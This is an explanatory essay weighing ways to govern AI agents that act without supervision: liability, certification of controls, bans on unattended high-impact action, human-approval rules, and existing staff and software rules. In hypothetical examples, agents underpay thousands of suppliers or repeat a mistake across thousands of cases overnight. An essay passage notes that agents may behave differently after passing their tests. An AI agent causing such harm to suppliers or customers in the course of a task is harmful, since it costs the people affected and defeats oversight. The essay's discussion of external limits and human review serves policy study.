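Some people would make the organisation that deploys an agent liable for the results and let it choose its own methods. The organisation knows its records, sets the agent's limits and profits from the savings, so it is well placed to decide which precautions are worth the cost. Regulators would not have to write technical rules that soon go out of date as agents improve.

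Liability works less well when nobody notices the harm or finds it worth pursuing. If a company's agent underpays 5,000 suppliers by $50 each, they lose $250,000 in total, but few would sue over $50. A supplier may also be unable to prove what happened without the company's logs. Relying on liability therefore also means requiring companies to keep records, report errors and repay people who haven't complained.

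Certification would help customers who can't inspect an agent. An independent laboratory could test the agent once for many buyers and would have less reason than the vendor to hide poor results. But the agent may behave differently once it connects to a customer's records, and the next update could invalidate the certificate. Certifying the controls around the model is more practical. A laboratory can check that a gate refuses payments above a cap, that two copies of an agent can't spend the same allowance, and that the stop procedure works. These are conventional software tests, so their results remain valid when the model changes, provided the controls stay the same.

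The case for banning unattended action is strongest for decisions whose harm money can't repair, such as cutting off someone's medical care. A ban is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on estimating an error rate that nobody can measure. The six agencies come close to this position by asking for human approval of all high-impact actions. IMDA advises against using the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw as supplied in critical systems, including those that handle financial transactions.

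A law that requires human approval can fail if the reviewer approves everything. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command that an automated check would usually have stopped. Such a law should also require evidence that reviewers catch errors, and it should not discourage companies from adding automated checks.

Others would apply the existing rules for staff and software. Companies already limit what employees can spend, separate duties and audit payments, and the six agencies recommend managing agents within established security frameworks. This avoids arguments over what counts as an agent. Under a special law for agents, a vendor could relabel its product to escape the rules. But the agencies also warn that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. If a clerk misreads the refund policy, a colleague may correct the mistake after a few cases,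 whereas an agent can repeat it across thousands of cases overnight. Rules for software can also fall short because they often depend on a program behaving the same way after it passes its tests.

Existing rules and liability for results are a sensible basis for governing agents that pay suppliers, because most losses can be measured and the company can usually repay them. Agents' behavior varies, so the main additions needed are limits enforced outside the model, repeated tests, and new approval when the model changes. An agent that decides who gets a job or medical treatment needs stricter rules, since later compensation may not undo the harm.
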